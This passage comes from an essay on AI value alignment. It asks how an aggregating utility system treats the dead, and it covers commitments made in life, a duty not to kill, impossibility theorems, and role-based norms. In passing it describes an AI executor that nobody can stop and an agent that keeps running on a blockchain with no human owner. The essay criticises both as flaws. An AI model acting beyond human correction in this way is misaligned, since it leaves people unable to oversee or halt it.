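Hibbard's system queries models of people, so it could technically keep querying the novelist's model after she dies, just as it queries parents' models on behalf of their children. Giving her zero is therefore a choice, but continuing to count her model would bring back the problem of the dead outnumbering the living. Somebody would also have to decide how the model may be used to speak for her. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), on AI representations of the dead, points out that a survivor's relationship with the dead person may justify access to her data without giving the survivor broad authority to speak for her.

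A more limited solution is to record specific commitments while the person is alive and keep them outside the average. The novelist could set aside £20,000 for an editor, and the system would treat that money as already spent when comparing projects for the living. An update could then change everyone's ratings without cancelling her instruction. This requires a utility function over world-histories, since the value of paying an editor depends on whether somebody promised it. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues for assessing each party's satisfaction over a whole course of events.

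Two speculative designs give such commitments to separate agents. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a person signs an "agentic will", which an autonomous AI executor starts to carry out once witnesses have verified the death. Visitors to the project's website draft their own instructions in an interview, then watch a rehearsal of what their agent would do. This lets them correct instructions that turn out badly. But an executor that nobody can stop has all the faults of a perpetual trust.

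*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) starts from the opposite problem, an agent that keeps running on a blockchain after its owner dies. Logging, oversight and liability all depend on a human owner, so the death cuts the agent's only link to a human purpose. The project is a fictional technical standard from 2035 with rules for inheriting such agents. It suggests that a living person should be responsible for every commitment to the dead, with the power to end it when the money runs out or the purpose becomes pointless. The novelist's editor would easily meet this condition, but a fund that had to promote her political opinions for ever would not.

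### A duty not to kill

Commitments protect some of a person's wishes after death, but they don't stop a system from trading Leo's life for small benefits to others. One remedy is to keep a duty not to kill separate from the average. The system would first rule out every action that kills somebody, then choose the highest-scoring action that remains, so no number of small gains could outweigh Leo's life.

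Hibbard distrusts written rules because he thinks they are always ambiguous, and that the judges who interpret them may not represent everybody and couldn't handle the number of cases a powerful system would meet. He points to machine translation, where learning from large amounts of text worked better than rules written by linguists. Yet his self-modelling agent contains a written rule. It compares how people rate an action's results by their values before the action and by their values afterwards. If the action raised the ratings by changing people's values, the agent gives it a score of zero.

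This filter wouldn't prevent killings. Suppose that before an action that would kill Leo, he rates a future without him at 0, Priya rates it at 0.9 and Tom at 0.8. The average is 0.57. Leo still counts as 0 after his death, so the average stays at 0.57 and the filter allows the action. A duty not to kill would have to be a separate rule.

Such a duty needs limits. If a new road exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, about ten will die, so a ban on every action that might kill somebody would forbid almost everything. The duty could forbid killing people as a means to an end, or exposing any person to more than a set level of risk without consent, and leave ordinary risks to the average. This definition would still be ambiguous in places, as Hibbard objects, but an average also relies on fallible judgement. He observes that slavery survived for most of a century after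 the United States constitution established a democracy. Majorities could also give high ratings to futures that are terrible for a few.

The duty also doesn't settle whom to save. If Priya and Leo will both die without a drug and there is only one dose, the zero rule gives it to Priya because she is more satisfied with her life. Nobody has killed Leo, but that is a bad reason to let him die. A system that allocates treatment should ignore such ratings and give people with similar medical prospects an equal chance.

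Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should not use a strict utility function. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all of several principles that most people find compelling. The proofs build a circle in which the principles make A at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and so on back to A, with at least one of these preferences strict. Eckersley proposes letting the system leave some comparisons open. At least two comparisons in the circle have to stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. For example, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

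The system could then ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option or choose at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is particularly bad when two patients need the same drug, since both would die.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of maximising everyone's combined preferences. The usual argument for this aim is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that if every person and the system itself obey the axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people often can't compare their own options on one scale, let alone their gains with other people's. They also think that no AI developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner for humanity, and that such a planner would concentrate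 a dangerous amount of power.

They propose that each system should follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant, for example, serves its user but refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. The norms might also give some people a veto. They could let copyright holders refuse to have their stories reproduced, even if most users might enjoy a system that did so. If an author can veto the copying of a story, it would be strange if Leo couldn't veto his own killing.

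On this view, a system need not decide what a dead person adds to an average. A system acting as the novelist's executor should carry out her valid instructions, because that is an executor's job. A system that plans sports halls should honor the funding already committed to her book, but has no reason to consider how she would have rated the hall. A hospital system needs norms for allocating scarce treatment, and these will differ from an executor's.

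A system can learn norms from examples, so they need not be written as the ambiguous rules Hibbard distrusts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people who rate a language model's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are already teaching it a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. A system could learn what a good executor does by studying many cases that people have judged, just as Hibbard's system learns what people value.

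A harder objection is that the dead can't negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for norms that people *would* agree to, and the assurance argument for wills gives everybody who negotiates now a reason to protect reasonable last wishes. But their successors could renegotiate once the novelist is dead, and her wish would then be as insecure as it was under Hibbard's updates. One way to prevent this is to apply changes in the norms only to people still alive to hear of them. If a later generation decided to limit bequests for finishing books, a living novelist could make other plans, while the dead novelist's editor could still finish the book with the money she had left for it.
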